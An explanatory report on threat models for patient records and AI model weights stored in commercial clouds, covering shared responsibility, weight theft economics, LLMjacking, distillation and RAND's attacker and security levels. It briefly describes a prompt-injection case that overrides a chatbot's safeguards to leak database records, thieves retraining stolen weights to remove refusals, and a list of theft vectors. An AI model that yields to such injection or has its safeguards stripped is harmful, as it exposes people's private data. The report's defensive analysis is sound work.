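# Threat models for personal records and AI model weights stored in commercial clouds

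## What is stored in a commercial cloud and who controls it

A commercial cloud is a set of data centres whose owner, the cloud provider, rents out storage and computing power over the internet. The three major clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers, called tenants, share buildings, networks and sometimes individual machines. Hospitals store medical files in these clouds, banks store account data, and chatbot companies store logs of what people typed. All of these are records, meaning confidential data about identifiable people.

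AI developers use the same data centres to store model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. RAND estimates that the weights of such models take up terabytes and expects them to grow substantially. A hospital and an AI developer therefore both keep their own files on someone else's computers.

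### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, against which routes of attack, and what they assume they can trust. The asset is the file. The attacker is a person or organisation, whose skill and money RAND grades on five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The route is the way in, such as a stolen password. The harm is the damage that follows and who suffers it. The trusted parties are the people, machines and programs that the defender has decided not to guard against.

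People often use "threat model" to mean only the attacker, as RAND does once when it calls high-priority state operations a threat model. Unlike a threat model, a risk assessment also estimates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents a threat model for the weights of a model that a developer runs on rented GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The possible attackers are another tenant on the same infrastructure, a stranger's GPU on the same internal network, and a person with physical access to the hardware. They would all reach the weights through raw memory or the wiring between chips. A competitor who obtained the weights could run the model at negligible cost. The threat model assumes that the operating system, drivers and serving software can be trusted, and the paper states that its defence fails if someone takes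 over the layer that runs the virtual machines.

In this model, a technician at the cloud provider who clips a probe onto a circuit board is an attacker, but the same technician working through the provider's own system software falls outside the model, and the defence does nothing to stop him. Two threat models can therefore cover the same asset and the same thief but lead to different conclusions about whether the file is safe, because they make different assumptions about what can be trusted.

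### Three kinds of service and who answers for them

Cloud providers sell computing in several forms. A customer can rent a bare virtual machine and install all the software on it. With a managed database or storage service, the customer stores and retrieves data, and the provider runs everything else. With a hosted AI service, the customer sends text, called a prompt, to a model on the provider's machines and gets an answer back. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference.

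The type of service determines how the provider and customer divide security duties, an arrangement called shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to Amazon and security "in" the cloud to the customer. The rows below on machines and databases follow that page, and the row on AI follows Microsoft.

| Service | Provider's duties | Customer's duties |
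|---|---|---|
| Rented machine (e.g. Amazon EC2) | Buildings, hardware, host system, virtualisation layer | Guest operating system and its updates, applications, firewall settings, data, permissions |
| Managed storage or database (e.g. Amazon S3, DynamoDB) | The same, plus operating system and storage or database platform | Data, encryption options, permissions |
| Hosted AI service | AI infrastructure, model hosting, platform-level safeguards | Sensitive data, security of prompts, legal compliance |

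Responsibility for software updates shifts from the customer to the provider as the service gets more complete. Microsoft lists data, endpoints (the devices people work on), accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility in every case, so if a hospital employee gives away a password, the hospital has to deal with it whichever service it has bought.

The division of responsibility is less settled for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) considers a case in which an attacker enters text that overrides a customer-service chatbot's safeguards, exposing personal data from a connected database. Under the framework, the model's developer is responsible for the model's vulnerability to such attacks and for documenting it.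 The cloud provider is responsible for isolating tenants from one another to contain the damage. The application's developer should have checked the input and prevented the chatbot from accessing the personal data, and the organisation that deployed it should have classified the data and decided what the chatbot could access. CoSAI expects the parties to blame one another if responsibilities are not divided in this way.

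The cloud provider and its customer divide the work of security, but a failure by either can harm people who are neither. A patient whose file leaks is equally exposed whether the hospital or the provider neglected its part.

### Permissions, keys, control plane and hypervisor

Four mechanisms decide who can read a file in practice.

Every request to a cloud is made under an identity, such as a person's or a program's account, whose permissions determine what the request can do. So a thief who has a doctor's password can do whatever the doctor's account is permitted to do.

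Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. Providers run services that hold these keys and use them on request, though customers can choose how much custody to keep.

The control plane is the provider's management software, which creates machines, grants permissions and issues keys. Customers reach it through a web console or their own programs, both of which send requests to the provider's network addresses, called service endpoints. According to Pluralsight's *Operating within the AWS Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS alone is responsible for securing its service endpoints.

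The hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and isolates them from one another. It runs underneath the customer's operating system, and without special hardware protection it can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

### The path of a patient record

Suppose a hospital keeps its files in a managed database and runs its own charting program on rented machines. When a nurse enters a blood result, it travels to the data centre as data in transit, encrypted between the two ends of the connection by TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page for Amazon's AI service Bedrock, sets TLS 1.2 as the minimum version. Someone who taps the cable gets only encrypted data, but the machines at both ends have the plain text.

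The database then writes the result to disk, where it becomes data at rest. If the disk is encrypted, a thief who steals it can't read the data. But the database decrypts the file for every request with the right permissions, so a nosy colleague, an administrator and a criminal with a stolen password would all receive it in plain form. Records also end up outside the database. AWS urges customers never to put confidential information such as email addresses into tags or name fields, because these may appear in billing or diagnostic logs.

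When a doctor opens the chart, the record becomes data in use. An ordinary program cannot sort or display encrypted text, so the software decrypts the record into the machine's memory. The charting program, the provider's hypervisor, and anyone with administrator rights on the machine can read it there. Whether a particular employee of the provider can access that memory depends on the provider's internal controls. Ordinary encryption does not protect data during processing. Confidential computing tries to do so by processing data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to read.

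The doctor may also ask a hosted AI model to summarise the chart. The record then travels as a prompt, over TLS, to machines that the hospital does not rent and cannot inspect. AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock does not store prompts and answers or share them with the models' developers, and that its abuse detection runs without human access. The hospital has to trust AWS to keep these promises, because the model cannot work on a prompt that stays encrypted.

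The company that handles a customer's data can depend on which product the customer buys. AWS customers can buy Claude, Anthropic's model family, through Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, the two differ in their features and in who operates the service. Verdict reports that AWS, rather than Anthropic, manages the data processing on Bedrock. A hospital that switches between the two may keep the same model and still be billed by AWS, but it would be trusting a different company with its patients' files.

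### The path of a set of weights

Model weights change constantly during training, when Jain and colleagues describe them as confined to a small number of tightly managed clusters. Once training is finished, the file no longer changes, and the developer has to put it wherever customers want to use the model.

Encryption protects this file in storage and in transit, as it does the blood result, but the two differ in who holds the copy. AWS keeps one account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates, and copies the developer's software into it. The developer cannot enter these accounts. Poolside, which sells its models through Bedrock, describes them as encrypted at rest inside such an account. This arrangement keeps developers away from the hospital's prompts, which is its stated purpose, but it also prevents them from looking inside the accounts that hold their own weights.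 The table of duties does not cover this copy of the weights, because the developer is neither the provider nor the customer for it.

To process requests, the server copies the weights from its main memory into GPU memory when the service starts, and they stay there unencrypted. In an ordinary deployment, the transfer is also unencrypted. The GPU rereads the weights at every step of generating an answer, and Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting this memory would make those reads prohibitively slow. A patient's record stays in memory while someone is working on it or while the database keeps it cached, but weights stay there for as long as the service runs, which is nearly all the time because customers expect to reach a model online at any hour.

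Who could read them at this point depends on who runs the serving machines. On machines the developer rents, its engineers could read them if they have administrator rights. On a service like Bedrock, the provider's operators with those rights could read them instead. In both cases, anyone who controls the hypervisor could also read them, and perhaps anyone who can attach a probe to the hardware.

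Managing their own encryption keys gives customers less control than they might hope. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how customers can use a key they manage to encrypt models they have customized. Bedrock then creates a grant, a standing permission to use that key, and sends decryption requests under it. The customer can withdraw this permission, but Bedrock then cannot run the model because it cannot decrypt it.

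### How many buildings hold frontier weights

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed for a stock-market listing in 2026 and had to describe its contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under the amended filing, the company owes its three main clouds minimum payments even for capacity it never uses. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which reports a further commitment of up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) cites another agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, with the AI company SpaceXAI, with full capacity due in December 2026.

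These sums measure computing power, not the number of copies of the weights. Some of the capacity does not exist yet, and much of the rest is not used to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the remainder went into training, research and internal use. Those machines also need weights, whether finished or partly trained. They use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a protection built into one manufacturer's hardware will not cover every copy.

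Selling a model through several clouds creates more copies of its weights. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google. By April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, Claude was on sale on all three major clouds. Microsoft offers it on Azure alongside OpenAI's GPT models. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* describes how Google lets customers choose between global, regional and multi-region access. An answer from a given region has to come from a machine there with the weights loaded. If AWS's account of Bedrock holds for every model, a developer whose model runs in ten regions has at least ten stored copies with Amazon alone, not counting those in GPU memory.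 Reuters also points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and direct rivals, which means that competitors operate many of the machines on which Claude runs.

### Theft and what resembles it

Data theft means reading or copying data without permission. The owner still has the original and may not notice. Sabotage means changing the file, for instance by altering a patient's recorded blood group or tampering with weights so that the model misbehaves. Loss of service makes the file unavailable. Misuse of a model through its normal interface means getting it to do harmful work by asking, without copying the weights. RAND's study of model weights also distinguishes tampering, availability and misuse of legitimate interfaces from theft.

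Real incidents can combine several kinds of harm. Criminals who lock a hospital's database and demand a ransom cause a loss of service. If they copied the files first, they have also committed theft, and restoring a backup restores only the service. In LLMjacking, an attacker uses a stolen password to run a model at the victim's expense, which steals computing time but not the model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, copying its abilities without taking its weights.

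CoSAI's chatbot is harder to classify because the attacker used the normal interface and touched no weights. This is misuse from the model developer's point of view, but theft from that of the people whose records are in the database. Records and weights also differ in who needs to read them, which affects every defence. A doctor has to read a record to use it, so any working records system must constantly give somebody plain text. Hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let people run a model without being able to copy it.

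## What a thief gains from records and from weights

Anyone who can read a stolen patient record can use it, but stolen weights are useful only to someone with the computing power to run them. Many more people can therefore profit from stolen records than from stolen weights, although the weights may be worth far more to the few who can use them.

### The attacker's calculation

An attacker can estimate whether a theft is worth attempting:

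expected gain = (chance of success × value) − cost − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The value is the file's worth to the particular attacker, which is at most what he would have to pay to get the same benefit another way. If a spy could buy the same information for $10,000, stealing it is worth no more than $10,000 to his employer, however much the file cost its owner.

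The table applies this to an extortion gang, which copies files and demands money for not publishing them, and to a state intelligence service. The figure of about $43,000 per successful attack on a hospital is calculated from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. It multiplies the share of ransomware victims who paid, 31%, by the median payment, $139,875. All the other numbers are illustrative guesses.

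| Attacker and target | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Expected penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang, hospital records | 20% | $43,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,600 |
| Gang, frontier weights | 0.1% | $20 million | $2 million | $500,000 | −$2.48 million |
| State, hospital records | 50% | $2 million | $300,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 |
| State, frontier weights | 10% | $1 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |

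Even the $43,000 median is a rough estimate. It probably overstates what a thief would earn from a copy of the files alone, because many of those victims paid to get their systems working again. However, a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest payments.

The gang makes little from each hospital, but it can attack hundreds of them with the same tools. It would break even on stealing frontier weights only if they were worth $2.5 billion to it. The state service has more skill and less to fear, since it risks exposure or sanctions rather than prison. But if the developer's defences cut its chance of stealing the weights from 10% to 5%, its expected gain of $30 million becomes an expected loss of $20 million. Defences can therefore deter an attacker who cares about the cost, even if theft remains possible.

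### How thieves use records

Most people who steal records want money. Verizon found a financial motive in 99% of healthcare breaches and 98% of finance breaches, and espionage in 2% and 3%. (A breach can have more than one motive.) Across all industries, 88% of breaches had a financial motive and 13% involved espionage, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, Positive Technologies' summary of the same Verizon report.

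Extortion is the most common way to get the money. Verizon counted ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 48% of breaches, up from 44% a year earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports ransomware in only 13% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. The samples differ, since Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including insurers and police forces, while Mandiant counts its own investigations. In another 10% of Mandiant's cases, the criminals locked nothing but threatened to publish stolen data.

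The threat to publish stolen records may be becoming less effective. Fewer victims pay than before, and Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now concentrate on destroying backups so that victims cannot recover without the groups' help. A hospital that cannot treat patients has a more urgent reason to pay than one that fears embarrassment. Gangs can also demand money from the people whose records they stole, as a hacker did in 2020 to clients of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo.

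Fraud takes more work because the thief has to impersonate someone. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, from Becker's Hospital Review, lists identity theft and insurance fraud among the uses of patient data. Mandiant found criminals using stolen customer details in later phone scams. A caller who knows what someone ordered last month, or which clinic they attend, can more easily pass for the company or clinic.

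A thief who lacks the skill or patience for fraud can sell the records to someone who has both. The seller keeps a copy and can sell it again, so a buyer never knows how many others are trying to defraud the same people. A record's resale value also depends on whether it contains details that nobody can cancel, such as a date of birth or a diagnosis, or only a card number, which a bank can cancel within minutes. In one campaign that Mandiant followed, victims received extortion notes long after the thieves had copied their data, so the data had evidently kept some value.

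Criminals also sell access to victims' networks to other groups, which then steal or lock files. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and a second gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the first group now often breaks in on behalf of a partner instead of looking for a buyer afterwards. If so, prices on criminal forums cover a shrinking share of this trade.

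An intelligence service wants information about particular people. A diplomat's psychiatric history or a banker's debts could help it recruit or blackmail them, and a single file may be enough. Mandiant investigated several thefts in which groups linked to China targeted particular users or subjects. Spies seem to prefer other targets to hospitals, since Verizon found that espionage was a motive in 33% of breaches in public administration and 71% in utilities. But those figures probably undercount espionage in every sector, because an extortion gang has to tell its victim about the theft to get paid, whereas a spy has good reason to hide it. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions.

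### What stolen weights are worth

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, but saves only what they would otherwise have spent on a comparable model. A rival developer might save a large part of its training budget, while a fraud gang, which would never have trained a frontier model, saves only the price of using one.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and run filters and account checks on their own servers. Someone running the weights elsewhere avoids those filters and checks, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can't see the thief's prompts or cut off access. An intelligence service that wanted help breaking into foreign networks might value this privacy more than the money saved on training.

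Weights are less useful for learning how to build the next model. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) treats the methods behind a model as a separate asset from its weights. These methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and the memories of staff, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation. A thief with the weights can examine the finished model and train it further, but does not automatically learn which data and training methods produced it. A rival who wanted to catch up permanently might gain more by recruiting an engineer than by stealing the weights.

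The thief needs suitable hardware to get these benefits. A laptop is enough to search a million patient records, but running a model whose weights take up terabytes requires many connected GPUs. Renting those GPUs means putting the stolen file on another company's computers.

Selling the weights is hard too. Few organisations have both the hardware to run a frontier model and the willingness to buy a stolen one. A company that offered the model to the public would risk discovery, because the developer could recognise the model's answers or find a hidden mark in the file. A gang could avoid having to find a buyer by threatening to publish the weights unless the developer paid a ransom, shown in the table as $20 million. Paying would not guarantee that the weights stayed unpublished, since the gang could keep a copy. The gang would also attract far more attention from governments than it does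 by stealing a clinic's records.

Weights also lose value as better models appear. When Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was copying Claude's abilities, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). For a company competing on quality, last year's weights may be nearly worthless. A thief who wants a model to write malicious software loses less, because an old model can still do whatever it could when it was stolen. It loses value to this thief only when equally capable models become available without restrictions on writing such software.

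### Selling access to models without taking the weights

Criminals already make money from frontier models through LLMjacking, which leaves the victim with the bill. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) describes break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some bills reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, and some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a single day.

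Google found that one group of criminals breaks into companies and steals their API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service. Another group collects the stolen keys and sells subscriptions to the models they unlock. One such resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google concludes that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

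One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need to sell over 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so the criminals probably earned much less than the victim lost. But they had no training costs and needed no GPUs of their own.

A company can fall victim even if it does not use AI. In several cases, intruders used stolen keys to turn on AI services that were switched off in the victim's account. The same access can also expose records. One intruder searched the victim's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns, and performed the kind of storage operations that Google associates with data theft. A criminal who gets into a hospital's cloud account might therefore sell the patients' files and the AI access separately.

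For most criminals, selling model access through stolen keys is a better business than stealing weights. They can always offer the latest model, and the cloud provider supplies the hardware. But the victim can cancel the key. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins. The filters and monitoring also stay in place, so a customer whose requests the model refuses gets no more from Jet Night than from a legitimate subscription.

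### Whether cheaper substitutes make weight theft pointless

A sceptic could argue that hardly anyone needs to steal weights. A rival developer can copy a model's abilities through distillation, an ordinary user can pay for access, and anyone can download an open model, one with published weights, that is only a few months behind. In the calculation, the stolen file would then be worth only its advantage over the best of these substitutes.

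There is good evidence that rivals use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress that month. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and states that it greatly shortens development times and cuts costs.

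The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, and the agencies speak for a government that competes with China. ITPro's *What is AI distillation* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the charges and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The number of messages does not show how much they improved the copying models.

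Even if the accusations are entirely right, distillation is a poorer substitute for stolen weights than it looks. The copier needs a capable model of its own to train, and Anthropic points out that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. The cost is also easy to understate. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. The agencies also recommend several defenses for developers, none of which would stop a thief who already has the weights: varying their answers, showing less of the model's reasoning, or quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model.

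Some people who copy an AI model avoid its developer's defences by buying other people's conversations with it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts. Conversation logs are also records, so a thief might be able to sell the same file to a fraudster for its personal details and to an AI developer for the model's answers.

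Paid access is enough for anyone who wants to write software or letters, but it is less suitable for a user who must hide from the developer. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Resellers get around this, but the prompts still reach servers where the developer may detect and block them. If a developer has not put a model on sale, outsiders can't buy access to it or distil it, so stealing the weights may be the only way to get it.

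Open models do the most to reduce the value of stolen weights, because they cost nothing to download and nobody monitors their use. Tom's Hardware describes Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model of 2026, as nearly as capable as the best American models and far cheaper. A fraudster would hardly notice that an open model was a few months behind the best, but a state trying to find software flaws before its rivals might care a great deal if the newer model finds flaws that the older one misses.

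The argument is also somewhat circular. If the American agencies are right, Chinese open models stay close to the frontier partly because their developers distil American ones. If American developers stopped the distillation, the gap would widen and stolen weights would become more valuable. A developer that tightens its defences against distillation therefore has more reason to guard its weights.

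The sceptic is largely right about gangs, which can do nearly everything they want with open models and stolen keys. For states, whether theft pays depends on how much better the stolen model is than the alternatives. In the table, the state service breaks even when the weights are worth $700 million to it. If substitutes already provide four-fifths of the $1 billion in value, the weights add only $200 million, and the theft has an expected loss of $50 million. The attempt may still pay if the model can do something that no substitute can.

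### Known leaks of weights

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later someone posted the weights for public download, and hobbyists were soon running smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model.

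Both leaks started with people to whom the developer had given the file, so no outsider needed to break into the developer's systems. Because whoever posted the weights gave them away free, the calculation for a gang or a state does not explain these leaks well. A person who wants attention, or who thinks models should be public, may not need a buyer or a GPU.

The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the two leaks if "theft" means a break-in. The main public accusations of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the American agencies, concern distillation rather than copied weights.

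The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it, since developers and users would probably recognise it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one secretly, because a state that runs the copy on its own machines gives outsiders nothing to find. Companies often learn of intrusions from others. In 2025, outside parties alerted the victim in 34% of Mandiant's cases and the attackers themselves did so in 14%, but a thief who wants to keep using stolen weights in secret will not announce the theft.

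Many companies also keep their activity logs for only 90 days, while intruders using Brickstorm, a program that gives them hidden access to a network, stayed for an average of 393 days in the cases Mandiant describes. A developer that discovered such an intruder might therefore be unable to tell whether the weights had been stolen. Only a few companies hold frontier weights, so several years could pass without a theft even if the yearly risk were substantial.

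### The thief's gain, the owner's loss and the harm to others

A theft can cost its victims far more than it earns the thief. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year, which IBM attributes to higher costs of detection, escalation and lost business. Becker's Hospital Review reports an average of $6.64 million in healthcare. The global average is about 36 times Verizon's median ransom. This ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares an average with a median from a different set of victims, but most of the money clearly does not go to the thief.

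IBM's figures measure what a breach costs the organisation. Patients suffer separate harms if they lose a job after an employer learns of an illness, or stop telling doctors the truth. The hospital's interests can also conflict with its patients' when a gang demands a ransom. Refusing to pay makes such attacks less profitable, but the gang may respond by publishing the files. If the hospital pays, the patients still depend on the gang to delete its copy.

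The theft of model weights may harm people who have no connection to the developer. The developer loses part of its lead and perhaps some sales, but if the thief uses the model to attack a power company, the harm falls on that company and its customers. Anthropic makes a similar point about illegitimate distillation, which it expects to produce models without safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer that considered only its own likely losses would spend too little on security from the public's point of view, as would a hospital that ignored the harm to its patients.

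According to the American agencies, Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk for distillation and share them among their own developers. In these cases, the model's developer is paid for the answers that help a competitor catch up. In LLMjacking, the model's developer may also receive its usual fee, but the owner of the stolen account pays it.

### A model trained on patient files

A hospital might fine-tune an open model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as its patients' files. The resulting weights may also contain records, because language models can memorise passages from their training data, especially passages that occur many times, and repeat them in response to the right prompt.

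Anyone can download the open model this one came from, so a thief would gain only what the hospital added. The model would be an awkward source for a fraudster, because it may reproduce only some of the files and can generate plausible details about patients who never existed. The hospital's database would be a much better target for ordinary fraud.

An extortion gang, however, could threaten to publish the weights and let others search them for patient data, without extracting a single accurate record itself. The hospital would struggle to prove that nothing could be recovered. Mandiant describes a similar problem after ordinary intrusions, where an organisation without reliable logs may have to assume the worst case and disclose it.

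By comparing a model's responses to different texts, an attacker can sometimes infer whether a particular person's file was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If the hospital treats only addiction, a spy can learn of an official's illness this way without reproducing the record. Attackers can also try to reconstruct training data from a model's answers, which is called model inversion. IBM puts the average cost of a breach involving model inversion at $6 million, about $1 million above the general average, but this figure does not measure how often such attacks happen.

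The hospital therefore has to protect the model both as weights and as records. The kind of interface RAND recommends for frontier weights is not enough, because a permitted user might extract a patient's details just by asking questions. The hospital would have to restrict who can question the model about as strictly as it restricts who can open patients' records. It would also have to guard the copy on disk. Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a separate file, which may be small, and a thief who already has the open model needs only that file.

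## Grading attackers by what they can do

Whether a theft is worthwhile depends on the thief's chance of success, and so on the thief's skill and the victim's defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), grades the attacker's skill as an operational capacity (OC) and the victim's defences as a security level (SL), on matching five-step scales.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

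Each OC grade describes a single operation by its people, time, money and starting position.

| Grade | People | Time and maximum budget | Starting position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days, $1,000 | No tools or access | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, $10,000 | Own hacking tools and servers | A professional hacker working alone |
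| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months, $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | A famous ransomware gang, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical break-ins | A year, $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and wiretaps | A foreign intelligence service on a routine job |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of a leading state's few top-priority operations |

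The same attacker can appear in several rows. Even a skilled gang runs an OC1 operation when it sends the same crude attack to everyone on the internet. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

The budgets cover the operation itself and exclude what the attacker already owns. For example, a way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

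A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 operations, and each higher level corresponds to the OC category with the same number, but the claims are weaker near the top. SL4 should stop "most" OC4 operations, and SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Developers don't publish their levels. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much further behind. The estimate was her own, and she co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers.

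### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so before. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret. The table shows one vector from each category, with its feasibility score for each grade of attacker.

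| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | A software flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | A flaw in the access control software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing security altogether | An extra, less secure copy of the file | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
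| AI-specific attacks | An existing flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Side channels, such as a chip's radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access | Breaking a device's hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A supplier with access to the victim's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

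A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The experts estimated one operation's chance of success against an average technology company with SL1 defences, so the scores are a poor guide to how likely the same attack is to succeed against a company at SL3.

An attack counts as successful even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. LastPass, a password manager, lost data in a breach that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. After exploiting the flaw, the thieves still needed further steps to reach the company's data. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, the whole theft has about a 34% chance of working.

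Repeated attempts, however, raise the overall chance of success. A thief with a 10% chance each time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Yet Nevo and colleagues give a 10% chance a score of only 1, which they describe as "likely infeasible".

The researchers also used the scores to help decide which defences belong to which level. A defence against a particular vector starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so a programme against disloyal staff starts at SL3. The researchers adjusted the results after further discussions with the experts.

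### What the scores mean for files in a cloud

Amateurs have roughly even odds of making some progress by using exposed credentials or tricking an employee. A company that stores its files in a well-guarded data centre but leaves a working key in public code has therefore done little to keep amateurs out. Extra copies matter more as attackers become more capable, with the score for extra copies rising from 3 at OC3 to 5 at OC4. This is a problem for a developer that sells its model through three clouds and several regions.

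Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4:

- deliberate backdoors in security products
- model extraction, which reconstructs weights from a model's answers
- side channels
- evading physical access controls
- breaking hardware protection
- armed break-ins
- placing a trained agent among job applicants
- gaining leverage over the organisation, for example by investing in it

At OC5, the list also includes military takeover. A company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore most of the list, but one worried about states has to consider who might probe its rented chips and whether a new engineer already works for a government.

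RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model until SL3, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at SL2. A developer could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark and still lose its weights to one of its own engineers. Recruiting an insider is also easier than many people assume, because the recruiter can hide who he works for. For example, he can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who wants more openness.

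The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed most about side channels and about whether attackers have ready access to large numbers of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. On defence, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging such different views can suggest more certainty than any of the experts had.

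### What each security level adds

Each level includes everything below it. RAND presents the measures as benchmarks for security teams to adapt rather than as a compliance standard, though developers' voluntary safety policies use similar levels.

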